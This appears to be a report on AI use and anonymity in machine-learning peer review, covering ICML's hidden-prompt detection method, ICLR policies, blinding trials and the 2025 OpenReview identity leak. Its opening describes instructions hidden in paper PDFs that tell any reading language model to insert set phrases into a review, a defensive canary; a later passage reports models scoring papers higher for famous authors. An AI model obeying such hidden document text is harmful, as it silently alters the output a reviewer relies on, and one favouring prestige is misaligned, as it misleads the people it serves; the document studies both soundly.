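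*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML caught violations without a text detector. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the right pair by chance. A person then checked every match.

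ICML found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the author reviewing on the paper's behalf had broken the rule. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of any false match among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. That makes a match far stronger evidence than a detector's score, though the method catches only careless reviewers who paste in the model's answer. The rejected papers may have contained no AI text, and the rejections also penalized co-authors who had followed every rule.

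Hidden instructions can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes how Auer, a NeurIPS 2026 reviewer, converts papers into Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. He found an instruction in the first paper he reviewed, assumed its authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss the practice online.

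For its 2027 round, ICLR has replaced its general duty to disclose AI use with a detailed list. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to say whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods, helped with proofs or interpreted results, but only recommends disclosing that AI drafted parts of the paper. The policy therefore deals mainly with who did the research. The NeurIPS track's rule was about who wrote the text, so an automated author's paper would break it regardless of quality, but could satisfy ICLR's policy by disclosing what the AI did and naming a responsible person.

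ICLR 2027 also limits each author to 20 papers, at most one of which can have no author who has published at a major conference or journal in the field. If authors exceed a limit, ICLR desk-rejects papers at random until they are within it. An operator with no publications could submit only one paper under their own name, which limits the number of rejections they could resent. The organisers acknowledge that the one-paper limit may tempt newcomers to list an established co-author who did none of the work.

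ICLR's new *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who use AI to write or edit a review to submit their own original assessment with it. Senior area chairs and program chairs may read the original, but authors do not see it. If an author claims that AI wrote a review, the organisers can compare the two versions instead of relying only on a detector.

### Whom a rejected author blames

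Organisers usually announce desk rejections under their own names. Five signed the NeurIPS statement, four signed ACL's and seven signed ICML's. At ICLR, an anonymous area chair may have been the first to confirm that a reference was invented, but the program chairs checked it again and were responsible for the decision, which gives the area chair some protection from blame.

Going by Pangram's figures, reviewers probably dealt with more of ICLR's AI-heavy papers than the program chairs did. If 9% of the 19,490 papers were more than half AI text, there were about 1,750 of them. Even if all 779 desk rejections were AI-heavy papers, almost 1,000 would have been left for reviewers, unless the authors withdrew them. Emi also found that reviewers gave papers with more AI text lower scores on average. For most operators of automated authors, the person to resent would therefore be an anonymous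 reviewer.

The reason for a rejection also affects the strength of the author's grievance. Authors can argue with a reviewer's opinion, but they expect some reviewers to dislike their work. They can settle a dispute over whether a reference was invented by finding the source. A mistaken detector score is worse because it amounts to a false accusation of misconduct that the author may be unable to disprove. The operator of a fully automated system has a weaker complaint, since the detector would be right about the text, but could still object that nobody had judged the science.

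Detectors can also lead authors to accuse their reviewers. Pangram published its ICLR results online, so a rejected author could probably look up whether it had labelled a critical review as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues calculate that a false positive rate of 3% would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations across the more than 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025. ICLR told authors to report poor AI-generated reviews in a confidential message to the area chairs, which lets someone examine the evidence before the accusation spreads.

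None of the four conferences' statements mentions retaliation against organisers over these desk rejections. ICLR does describe threats and harassment in its 2026 round, but they began after reviewers' names leaked, and they pressured reviewers to change their scores.

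## Single-blind, double-blind and signed review: what trials and surveys found

The threats at ICLR began once authors could find out who had reviewed them. Long before that, researchers had run trials on revealing names in peer review, but mostly to learn whether reviews were fair and well written, not whether reviewers were safe. Some trials let reviewers see who had written a paper, and others let authors or the public see who had written a review. Only one journal in these studies counted harm to the people involved. The other evidence on exposure is indirect and comes from how reviewers behave when names are visible.

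### When reviewers know the author

WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review. For the 2017 conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin split the reviewers at random into two equal groups (*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, 2017). One group could see the authors' names and affiliations in the reviewing system, and the other could not. Each of the 500 papers was assigned to two reviewers from each group, although 47 ended up with only three reviews. Every paper therefore got both kinds of reviewer, so no author was put at a disadvantage by being assigned to only one condition.

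Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the scores of reviewers who could not see the authors' names. They then calculated how much an author's name or employer changed the odds of a positive score from reviewers who could see them.

| At least one author | Definition | Odds of a positive score multiplied by | Equivalent gain in paper quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at a top company | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 2.10 | 0.92 standard deviations |
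| Was famous | At least 3 earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications overall | 1.63 | 0.61 standard deviations |
| Worked at a top university | World's top 50 for computer science | 1.58 | 0.57 standard deviations |

If a paper had a 25% chance of a positive score from a reviewer who did not know the author, a top company's name would roughly double the odds and so raise the chance to about 41%.

Seeing authors' names changed which authors did well but did not make reviewers kinder or harsher overall. Reviewers who saw the names and those who did not gave similar average scores and wrote reviews of almost the same length, about 2,070 characters.

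The experiment has weaknesses. Quality ratings from two blinded reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so some of the apparent favouritism may be real quality that the blinded scores missed. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid on, and those who could see names bid on about a fifth fewer papers and leaned towards top universities and companies. Some may have picked a paper because they already admired the author's work. Tomkins and colleagues stopped the experiment before the reviewers' discussions, so it cannot show how many final decisions would have changed.

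Tomkins and colleagues also describe a trial that did not need to measure papers' quality, because every reviewer got the same one. Okike and colleagues wrote a fake study, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and sent it to 256 reviewers with a journal's help. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the famous names were significantly more favourable than those who did not. In an experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, however, authors from mid-ranking institutions and from outside academia did better when reviewers knew who they were, while authors from the top institutions did about the same either way.

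### Preprints and reputation at ICLR

ICLR uses double-blind review but lets authors post preprints, which are drafts put online before a conference has accepted them. A reviewer who has seen the preprint knows who wrote the paper. Two studies from 2026 use this gap in the blinding to compare papers whose authors were identifiable to reviewers with papers whose authors probably were not.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, analysed the ratings of more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They treated a paper as open in practice if its preprint appeared before reviewing began, and as blind if no preprint appeared before the decisions. Among papers that received a decision, 38% were open and 49% were blind. The researchers excluded the rest, whose preprints appeared during the review, and then sorted the authors' institutions into ten tiers of prestige.

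Ratings rose with prestige in both groups, as they would if prestigious institutions produced better papers. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the prestige of all a paper's authors, ratings rose by 0.071 points per tier in the open group and 0.050 in the blind group. The difference adds up to only about 0.19 points between the bottom and top tiers, on a scale from 0 to 10. It was smaller and not statistically significant when they used only the first author's prestige. Authors who post preprints also tend to come from more prestigious institutions, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound.

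Zhao and colleagues found that reputation had the largest effect near the cut-off, where even a small advantage can decide whether a paper is accepted. It made the most difference to whether a paper reached an average rating of about 3.5 to 4.5, and barely mattered for very weak or very strong papers.

To separate reputation from quality, they also asked five language models to review 600 of the submissions several times, changing only a line about the author. Four of the five models gave a paper between 0.2 and 0.6 points more when the line described a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations than when it described someone little known. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception. These are not human reviewers, but the result is useful in one respect. A language model has no career for an author to damage, so reviewers can favour famous people without being afraid of them. (The models may,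 of course, have picked up the habit from text by people who were.)

Area chairs have the most freedom over papers with mixed reviews. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) examined 10,416 such papers submitted to ICLR from 2019 to 2025. They found that, among papers with the same reviewer scores, area chairs were less likely to accept those with no author from a top-25 computer science institution. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. It came almost entirely from papers with a preprint, where it was 3.4 points, compared with 0.2 for papers without one.

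These estimates are less certain than they look, because gaps of this size often appeared by chance when Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels at random. The ICLR 2026 gap, which they had planned in advance to test, was 2.8 points across 5,486 borderline papers. It passed that check and is their best evidence that the difference is real.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If so, those authors' accepted papers should have been cited more. They were cited less, although prestige itself attracts citations and may hide the effect of a higher standard. One explanation is that area chairs who recognise an author treat the institution as a clue to the paper's quality. The study cannot show that any particular area chair had seen a preprint, and authors who post preprints may differ in other ways from those who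 do not.

The two studies could both be right about where the advantage arises, though they seem to disagree. Zhao and colleagues found it in reviewers' ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable gap in ratings and placed the advantage in the area chair's decision, but they had selected papers with similar ratings, which left little room for a ratings gap to appear.

### What blinding hides about an automated author

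Double-blind review can hide from the reviewer that an author is a machine and which company runs it. A reviewer who knows neither cannot favour the paper because of the company or judge it leniently out of fear. Zochi's paper, for example, would have looked like any other anonymous submission.

The company's name is probably the more valuable of the two facts. At WSDM, a top company's name helped a paper more than a famous author or a top university did. A well-known AI developer therefore loses an advantage when its name is hidden. Hiding the name also lets a PhD student who might one day want a job there reject the paper without thinking about that job.

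None of these studies measured fear, however, and fear is a poor explanation for their results. WSDM's reviewers were anonymous to authors, so even those who knew a paper came from Google had little reason to expect consequences. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*, a small study of the *Finnish Medical Journal*, found that 67% of invitations led to a review before the journal switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2017, and 66% did afterwards. If reviewers had been nervous about judging named authors, the switch should have made them easier to recruit.

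The operator also controls much of what the reviewer learns. It can post a preprint with the company's name on it, as ICLR allows, and gain whatever benefit the name brings, or it can keep the name private. If the conference requires authors to disclose AI use, as ICLR 2027 does, the reviewer can learn that a machine did much of the work without learning who owns it. The disclosure could lower the paper's chances, since many researchers distrust AI-written papers, but it gives the reviewer no particular company to fear.

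The prestige studies don't show how reviewers would treat an author they knew was an AI system. Famous people and institutions benefit because reviewers associate them with good work. An AI system's name might hurt a paper, or help it if the system had a strong record.

### When authors know the reviewer

The longest series of trials on naming reviewers comes from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal in London. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) sent each eligible paper to two reviewers and randomly decided whether the authors would learn a reviewer's name. Editors and authors then rated the reviews. ASAPbio, which keeps a register of peer review experiments, reports that naming reviewers had no important effect on their work, but significantly more of them declined to take part. The *BMJ* began naming its reviewers to authors in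 1999.

A later trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might...* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), studied 471 papers that the *BMJ* received in 1999 and 2000. Authors saw the reviewer's name in every case. About half of the reviewers also learned that the journal might publish their signed review on its website if it accepted the paper. The journal posted nothing about rejected papers.

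Between these two trials, Walsh and colleagues (2000) ran another at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Two later works report its results. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* gives the numbers on willingness and quality, and *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes the effects on tone, time and recommendations.

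| Trial | Willingness to review | Quality | Recommendation | Time and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999: name shown to authors | Significantly more refusals than among anonymous reviewers | No important effect | No important effect | No important effect on time |
| Walsh and colleagues, 2000: signed review | 245 of 322 reviewers (76%) agreed to sign | 5.5% higher when signed | Signed reviews more often favoured publication | Signed reviews took longer and were more courteous |
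| van Rooyen and colleagues, 2010: signed review might go online | 568 of 1,039 people approached (55%) declined | No significant difference | 62% favoured acceptance, against 57% in the other group (not significant) | 25 minutes longer, at about three hours |

Signing therefore does not ruin reviews, since at worst it made psychiatrists somewhat more generous, and that did not clearly happen at the *BMJ*. The difference may come from the size of the field. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a general medical journal draws on a very wide pool of reviewers, who are less likely than reviewers in a small specialism to depend on the people they judge. Many machine-learning subfields are closer to the small specialism.

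The refusals matter more for the question of exposure. The 55% refusal rate in the later *BMJ* trial is hard to interpret, because the journal mentioned the study to everyone it approached and had no ordinary refusal rate for comparison. Some people were surely just busy, but anyone who dreaded having their name online could decline at that point. Nobody who had agreed dropped out after learning which group they were in. The trial therefore measured the effect of signing only on people who had agreed to take part. Walsh's trial has the same limitation, since almost a quarter of the reviewers would not sign.

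This makes the reassuring results on quality difficult to apply to machine-learning conferences. A doctor can decline to review for the *BMJ* without penalty, but an author with three papers at ICLR has to review, and would still have to if the conference started naming reviewers. Some of the signed reviews would then come from people who were afraid to sign, and no medical trial shows what those reviews would be like.

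### Publishing reviews without names

Publishing a review is a milder step than signing it, and closer to what ICLR does. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewing at five journals before and during an Elsevier pilot, using 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017. Publishing the reports did not significantly reduce people's willingness to review. The journals did not assign papers to the policy at random, so other changes over those years could have hidden an effect, but the sample is far larger than in any of the medical trials.

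This and the refusals at the *BMJ* suggest that reviewers object much more to having their names published than to having their reviews published. That makes sense as long as the reviews cannot be traced back to them.

A reviewer's name can also be revealed by another reviewer who took part in the discussion of a paper. *Effect of Blinding and Unmasking on the Quality of Peer Review* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes the design of a *BMJ* trial of 527 manuscripts that tested naming reviewers to each other. The journal's researchers later reported that this improved reviews, but too little to matter to an editor. Conferences could probably hide reviewers' names from one another without losing much quality in the written reviews. This may not hold for their discussions, since a reviewer may argue differently with a stranger than with a known expert.

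### The one count of harm, and how authors see a bad review

The *BMJ* included a "yellow card" with every paper it sent out for review, so that reviewers and authors could tell the editor in confidence about any harm caused by signed review. Van Rooyen and colleagues write that the journal received one such report in nearly five years.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that naming reviewers can be safe, and it is encouraging, but it has obvious gaps. A reviewer who loses a grant because an offended author sat on the panel will probably never know why, and others may not have bothered to report a rude email. The people who ran the system worked for a journal committed to open review, although that is no reason to think they ignored reports.

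In the same trial, the *BMJ* asked authors to rate their reviews before telling them its decision or the reviewer's recommendation. When the reviewer had recommended rejection, authors rated the review 0.6 points lower than editors did on a five-point scale, well above the 0.4 that the journal considered important. Across all reviews the difference was only 0.26. Authors could evidently tell from the text that a review was hostile to their paper, and they thought less of the review. A rejected author is likely to believe sincerely that the reviewer was incompetent, even when a neutral editor would disagree.

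### What machine-learning researchers fear

Rao and colleagues' survey of 2,385 conference participants is the best evidence on how exposed reviewers in machine learning feel. The organisers of ICLR 2025 emailed it to that year's authors, reviewers and area chairs. They answered between 26 August and 7 September 2025, before the OpenReview leak, so their answers describe how people felt while the system was working as intended.

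Rao and colleagues asked respondents whether they feared being identified when a conference might publish their reviews; 33.2% said yes and about 45% said no. The fear did not vary clearly with seniority, but respondents who were comfortable commenting on papers under their own names were much less worried.

Most respondents said that openness did not change how critical they were. About 12% said they were harsher at conferences that publish reviews, and 6% said they were gentler. But among those who felt most strongly that they might be identified, 26% said they were gentler and 17% harsher. Some who gave reasons wanted to avoid public fights with authors or commenters, and some mentioned retaliation or damage to their reputation.

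Even the possibility of exposure appears to soften some reviews, but this is based on what reviewers said about themselves, and nobody compared their answers with the reviews they wrote. The reviewers who said they were afraid may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to fear. The survey reached people who had chosen to take part in ICLR, a fully open conference, so researchers who avoid it because its reviews are public would have had less chance to answer.

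Rao and colleagues asked respondents to rank five possible effects of publishing everything. Respondents worried most about resubmission bias, where later reviewers mark down a paper because they know another conference rejected it. About 60% ranked reviewers' reluctance to criticise fourth or last. Sixty-one people wrote in to suggest naming all reviewers, or at least the worst offenders. Many reviewers are also authors, and some of them want to know who reviewed their papers.

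### Why publishing rejected papers is a trade-off

Only 27.1% of respondents wanted conferences to publish every rejected manuscript, even though 71.9% reportedly believed that doing so could deter low-quality AI submissions. Only 648 people answered the deterrence question, because Rao and colleagues added it after the survey had started. It asked respondents to tick statements from a list, and none of the statements simply said that publication would deter bad papers. The 71.9% seems to count everyone who did not tick the statement denying a deterrent effect, which would include people with no firm opinion.

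The gap between the two figures is still easy to understand, because publication also deters good submissions. Of the authors surveyed, 28.4% said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences. When asked to choose, about 45% of the 648 respondents preferred to deter very poor papers at the risk of losing legitimate ones, and 38% preferred the reverse.

Openness also benefits reviewing. About 60% of respondents said public reviews had helped them learn to write their own. Rao and colleagues also had GPT-5 check one review of each accepted paper from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. At ICLR, the more open of the two, 88% of the statements the model could check against the paper were correct, compared with 81% at NeurIPS. The conferences differ in other ways, including how long authors have to reply, so openness may not be the cause.

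The drawback for reviewers is that a collection of their writing becomes public. A rejected ICLR author can search the reviews of other papers for one that uses the same phrases or demands the same missing citation. Each extra sample makes it easier to identify a reviewer from their writing, and the reviews stay online permanently while the tools for doing this improve.

NeurIPS creates a smaller version of the same problem and lets the author control it. An operator with a grievance could release a harsh review and invite the public to attack it, while one embarrassed by a rejection can keep it private.

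A conference could avoid part of the trade-off by publishing a rejected paper, its authors' names and the decision, while keeping the reviews private. None of the three models in Rao and colleagues' survey works this way. The question behind the 71.9% figure was about publishing rejected papers with their authors' names and did not mention reviews. With private reviews, authors would face the same embarrassment, but outsiders would have much less text to search. The public would lose the explanation for the decision, and newcomers would lose examples of how reviewers criticise weak work, which are often more instructive than praise for a good paper.

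### How far the findings apply to automated authors

Every author in the signed-review trials was a person, who usually worked in the same profession as the reviewer. A doctor who bullies a *BMJ* reviewer may meet them at a conference or need their goodwill later, which could discourage bullying. But the same doctor may also be able to hurt the reviewer quietly, by opposing a grant or a promotion. Opponents of signed review worry about this kind of damage to relations within a field.

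An automated author can't sit on a hiring committee, though its operator might if the operator is an academic or a large employer. Otherwise, quiet retaliation is mostly unavailable, but public attacks are still possible. The *BMJ*'s single report in five years is therefore weak evidence about automated authors. It reflects how doctors treated each other around the turn of the century, when anyone who wanted to attack a reviewer had to write the attack themselves.

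The leniency in Walsh's trial may not carry over to AI-written papers either. Reviewers can soften a signed review because they fear the author or because they don't want to hurt someone's feelings. If they knew that a machine had written the paper, the concern for feelings would largely disappear, and the fear might grow, depending on who ran the machine. The trial cannot separate these two motives, so it is not a good basis for predicting whether signed reviews of AI-written papers would be kinder or harsher.

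Publishing rejected papers deters people by embarrassing those named on them, so when the author is an automated system, the policy can only deter its operator. It should have some effect on companies that use acceptances to promote their systems, but almost none on someone who submits under an unfamiliar name and does not care what a search for it turns up. ICLR would also still publish the reviews that person needs to start looking for the reviewer.

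## The OpenReview leak of November 2025

In November 2025 a fault in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs to anyone who knew how to request them. This removed the need to identify reviewers from their writing style, which takes time and may fail. The leak happened in the middle of the discussion period for ICLR 2026. The conference's organisers soon received reports of threats, harassment and bribery, and they undid more than two weeks of reviewing to limit the damage.

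The leak is the closest thing to a test of what happens when reviewers at a large machine-learning conference suddenly lose their anonymity, though most of the evidence about what happened comes from the organisers.

### How one fault reached every conference

OpenReview keeps a profile for every user and records who holds which role on each paper. Some people need to search these records, such as organisers listing a conference's reviewers. One of the profile searches failed to check whether the person searching had permission to see the names it returned, so an outsider could find out who had written, reviewed or overseen a particular paper. Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025), a company blog post, quotes a statement in which OpenReview acknowledged "unauthorized access to the identities of normally anonymous roles".

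The fault was in OpenReview itself, not in ICLR's settings, so it affected every conference that used the platform, including NeurIPS, ICML and ACL. Pineau, Precup and colleagues (2025) report in *A Message from AI Research Leaders* that the platform handled more than 1,300 conferences and workshops and over 278,000 submitted papers that year. A conference with its own system would have avoided the leak, but it would have had to secure that system itself.

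ICLR's reviewers were especially vulnerable because their reviews were already public, so anyone who had a reviewer's name could read what that person had written about the paper. NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors choose to, so a stranger who learned a NeurIPS reviewer's name would often have had no review to connect it to, though the paper's own authors would have had one.

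The official statements mention only identities. Atoms found no sign in them that passwords or private messages had leaked. In *ICLR = I Can Locate Reviewer*, a forum user called root claims that the search also returned email addresses, job histories and sometimes the name of a person's doctoral supervisor. Nobody has confirmed this, but OpenReview profiles hold such details. If the claim is right, someone who wanted to complain about a PhD student to their supervisor could have found the supervisor's name in the same search.

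### From 27 November to 1 December

ICLR published a log of its response in December 2025, and Atoms reproduces OpenReview's record of the first hour. Together they give this sequence, in US Eastern time:

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November, 10:09 | ICLR's workflow chair, who manages the reviewing system, reports the fault to OpenReview |
| 10:12 | OpenReview acknowledges the report and starts to investigate |
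| 11:00 to 11:10 | OpenReview installs the fix and tells ICLR |
| 12:09 | ICLR learns that a dataset covering 10,000 of its submissions is circulating |
| 13:00 | ICLR makes a public statement on X |
| 16:30 | ICLR stops reviewers from editing their reviews |
| 17:47 | OpenReview makes a public statement on X |
| 28 November, 05:30 | ICLR finds comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers, all posted by one user |
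| 10:00 | ICLR tells authors, reviewers and area chairs that it will restore the earlier reviews and replace the area chairs |
| 21:30 | OpenReview finishes restoring the reviews |
| 23:00 | Every paper has a new area chair |
| 29 November, 12:28 | ICLR explains these changes on X |
| 1 December, 22:08 | ICLR sends area chairs a new timetable and tells reviewers what support they can get |

OpenReview fixed the fault within about an hour of ICLR reporting it, but somebody had already copied the names. ICLR asked the websites hosting the dataset to remove it, and by 1 December all the public copies it knew of were offline, though these requests could not remove any privately saved copies.

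The comments on 600 papers put reviewers' names on the papers' own pages, beside the reviews, where people could see them without first getting hold of the dataset. ICLR had stopped reviewers from editing 13 hours before it found the comments, but it had left public commenting open. OpenReview then deleted the comments and blocked the user who posted them, and public commenting closed. An outsider could not have posted such comments at a conference that keeps its papers private during review.

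ICLR reports that it identified the person who "widely shared the names of authors and reviewers", and that ICLR and OpenReview banned that person. It does not say whether the same person also posted the comments. In December, ICLR wrote that several "malicious actors" had copied the data, but in its later retrospective on the round it describes a single malicious user who copied and released it.

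### Pressure on reviewers

According to ICLR's December post, the organisers heard almost immediately about possible collusion between authors and reviewers. Their investigation then found people who were neither authors nor reviewers "harassing, intimidating and offering bribes to multiple reviewers". In the retrospective, ICLR adds that these approaches made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores, and that many cases came from people outside the ICLR community.

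The organisers' account that the abuse happened is credible, because they had access to the reports and had some reason to play down a problem that reflected badly on their conference. Its scale is unknown because ICLR gives no count of threats, bribes or affected reviewers. "Multiple reviewers" could mean five people or several hundred out of about 18,000. ICLR does not quote any of the messages, so readers cannot judge how serious the threats were.

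ICLR does not attribute any of this to AI agents or say whether any of the papers involved were AI-written. The leak shows that some people will use reviewers' names against them, but it provides no example of an automated author or its operator doing so.

The leak also came after ICLR had published its reviews but before it had published its decisions, so an author with low scores could still gain something by frightening or paying a reviewer. ICLR mostly describes pressure to change a result, whereas an author who attacks a reviewer after being rejected gets nothing except revenge. Someone willing to threaten a reviewer for a better score might not bother once the score is final, though others might become angry only when they are rejected.

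ICLR does not explain why outsiders cared about the scores. Some may have been acting for an author, and others may have wanted to cause trouble. Someone who works for an operator but is not listed on its paper would also count as an outsider, and ICLR would have no submission of theirs to reject.

### What people reportedly did with the names

Root's post covers what happened on social media, which the organisers mostly leave out. It appeared on the forum of CSPaper, a service that offers AI-assisted reviews and so benefits from doubts about human reviewing. Much of the post relies on screenshots and messages that outsiders cannot check.

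root reports that authors emailed some reviewers to ask for a higher score, and that a few of the emails offered money. ICLR attributed the bribes it found to third parties, so either the two accounts describe different cases or one of them is imprecise. Other authors looked up their harshest critic and concluded that the person was a competitor. One reportedly found that the reviewer had written a rival submission.

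People also searched for reviewers who were already notorious. One had given several papers nearly the same list of 40 weaknesses and 40 questions, and users identified an academic as the culprit. Another had given a 0 to a paper that root calls obviously AI-generated nonsense, although two other reviewers had each given it an 8. Users identified this reviewer as a postdoctoral researcher and praised them as a hero.

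If root's account is accurate, a reviewer who tried to stop a machine-written paper lost their anonymity without choosing to and gained admirers. That is encouraging, but people happened to agree with the reviewer. The same search would have exposed a reviewer who had wrongly dismissed an honest paper as AI-generated, and that reviewer could have expected much worse treatment.

Within a day, according to root, a website was ranking ICLR's reviewers from most strict to most lenient. Others compared average scores by country, which root considers unreliable because the samples were small and reviewers had judged papers on different topics. Someone with a grievance could use a ranking of strict reviewers to present one harsh review as part of a pattern.

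Some researchers saw the leak as an argument for less anonymity. Atoms describes a widely shared post by the researcher Jiaxuan You, who proposed that reviewers should stay anonymous as long as they review in good faith, and that a conference could name those whom its programme committee had confirmed to be persistently irresponsible. This would leave the decision to the committee instead of to angry authors. But it would also give rejected authors a reason to campaign for a reviewer's exposure, and the committee would have to resist them when the reviewer had merely been strict.

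### Warnings from the conferences

The conferences responded to the leak by threatening penalties. ICLR warned in its first statement, which Atoms quotes, that anyone who used or shared the names would have all their submissions desk-rejected and be banned for several years. ACL announced similar penalties, as well as possible suspension from OpenReview. In *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, NeurIPS 2025 also threatened removal from the meeting and referral to "institutional authorities", which could include a researcher's university. NeurIPS was due to meet the following week, so authors and newly identified reviewers might soon have been in the same building. OpenReview said it would contact law enforcement agencies in several countries.

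ICLR later carried out part of its threat. It investigated every report of collusion, threats or harassment, banned the offenders who belonged to its community and desk-rejected their papers. It has not said how many people or papers this affected.

As root points out, the ban on any use of the names meant that an author who discovered that a reviewer had a real conflict of interest could not report it without admitting to having looked at the leaked data. Some biased reviews may have gone unchallenged as a result. The rule was still sensible, because an exception for legitimate complaints would have given every author an excuse to look.

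### How ICLR repaired the round

ICLR took three main steps, all within 37 hours of the first report. It froze the discussion, so that a reviewer who had been threatened or bribed could no longer change a score. It restored the text and scores of all reviews as they were at the start of the discussion period, which cancelled any changes already obtained by pressure. It also gave every paper a new area chair. The dataset listed the old area chairs, and nobody could look up the new ones because the fault had been fixed.

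The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers and area chairs, which they called the simplest option. They rejected it because the reviewing load would have been unreasonable and disrupted other conferences. ICLR had collected some 76,000 reviews from people who also review for its competitors, and a second set would have taken weeks of unpaid work. They also rejected doing nothing, because they feared it would discredit the accepted papers and encourage similar attacks in future.

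The choice left reviewers exposed, which ICLR does not discuss. The new area chairs were anonymous again, but the reviewers were the same people, whose names remained in every private copy of the dataset. Freezing the scores removed the incentive to threaten reviewers for a higher score, but it did not stop an author from retaliating in January, when the decisions came out.

ICLR rejected about 43% of its valid submissions and collected 3.9 reviews per submission. If the 10,000 papers in the dataset were typical, about 4,300 were rejected, which gives roughly 17,000 pairings of an identified reviewer with a rejected paper. Many of those reviewers will have argued for acceptance, and most authors never saw the dataset.

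ICLR's retrospective, written after the decisions, mentions no new wave of attacks on these reviewers. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence because quiet revenge can go unnoticed, as at the *BMJ*, and the retrospective covers the incident in two paragraphs.

### What authors and area chairs lost

During ICLR's discussion period, authors try to change reviewers' minds by answering questions, running new experiments and revising the paper, and a satisfied reviewer may raise the score. ICLR erased all such increases, along with any decreases, because it could not tell honest changes from corrupt ones.

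New area chairs could still read the authors' replies and the reviewers' comments, so an author whose reviewer had written "my concerns are resolved" kept some benefit, but one whose reviewer had raised the score without comment had no evidence of the change. Authors still waiting for a reviewer's response on 27 November never got one, although they had six days left to revise their papers.

The new area chairs did much of the extra work. For papers they had not handled before, ICLR asked them to estimate how each discussion would have ended if it had continued normally. It extended their deadline to 6 January, put them in groups of three to consult on difficult cases, and recruited emergency area chairs to take papers from those who wanted fewer. It aimed to announce decisions before 26 January, instead of on the original date of 22 January.

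ICLR argued that this was not a major departure from normal practice, because area chairs always weigh the reviews, the authors' response and their own opinion, and often handle papers whose reviewers have stopped responding. That is true of individual papers, but in 2026 it applied to all of them at once, and area chairs had to rely on their own judgement much more than usual.

As evidence that the repair worked, ICLR reports that reviewers' opinions and acceptance were related in a similar way to earlier years. This makes it unlikely that area chairs ignored the reviews or decided at random. But ICLR did not publish the figures or say whether it compared the restored scores with past years' initial or final scores. An overall pattern can also look normal even if many papers get different decisions than they would have after a full discussion.

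Another possible drawback is that area chairs relied more on authors' reputations. Ibrahim and colleagues found a larger gap between authors from leading institutions and others at ICLR 2026 than in earlier rounds. The extra discretion may have contributed, but the earlier estimates were too noisy for a firm comparison.

### When the fault began

In December ICLR said it had received reports that people might have known about the fault and exploited it from 11 November. ICLR posted its reviews and opened the discussion that day, which is why the organisers restored the reviews to that point. Root dates the first discoveries to about the same day and claims, citing screenshots, that a researcher emailed OpenReview a warning with examples on 12 November and never received a reply. If this is true, OpenReview could have acted 15 days before its quick fix on 27 November.

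In its retrospective, ICLR gives a slightly different date for the fault, placing its appearance at the start of the author response period, three weeks before the malicious user copied the data. But 11 November was only 16 days before OpenReview closed the fault, so either "three weeks" is approximate or the fault is older than the response period.

An earlier start would make little difference to the scores, because authors had not yet seen their reviews and had less reason to pressure anyone. It would matter more to reviewers, because more people could have looked up names and kept them while the fault was open. Someone who looked up a single paper would have had no reason to publish anything.

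### How many papers the dataset covered

ICLR put the dataset at over 10,000 papers, or "45% of the conference", but 10,000 is 51% of the 19,525 valid submissions it later reported. For both figures to be right, the total would have to be over 22,000. ICLR may have included incomplete or invalid submissions in its December count, but it does not say so.

Whichever percentage is right, it applies only to papers in the circulated dataset. The fault exposed the reviewers of every paper on the platform, and someone who looked up a paper privately would not have added it to the dataset. ICLR therefore reassigned all its area chairs, including those whose papers were not in the dataset.

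### What the server logs showed at ACL Rolling Review

OpenReview promised to examine its server logs, email everyone whose identity had leaked and publish further reports. Logs record the requests a system receives, so they can show which papers somebody looked up. They are less useful for identifying who made a request, especially if the person did not log in.

After studying the logs, OpenReview's leaders met the organisers of ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that reviews papers in regular cycles for ACL's conferences. In their *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), the organisers describe the effect as "very minor" compared with ICLR. The leak exposed the area chair or senior area chair of nine papers. Reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews before the incident, so pressure could have affected only a few very late ones.

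The service replaced the exposed chairs on all nine papers so that the papers would receive objective meta-reviews and the chairs would be at less risk of retaliation for negative ones. ICLR, by contrast, justified its own reassignment mainly as a way to stop malicious people from influencing decisions. The organisers stressed that they had acted as a precaution and had no evidence that the papers' authors had made the requests.

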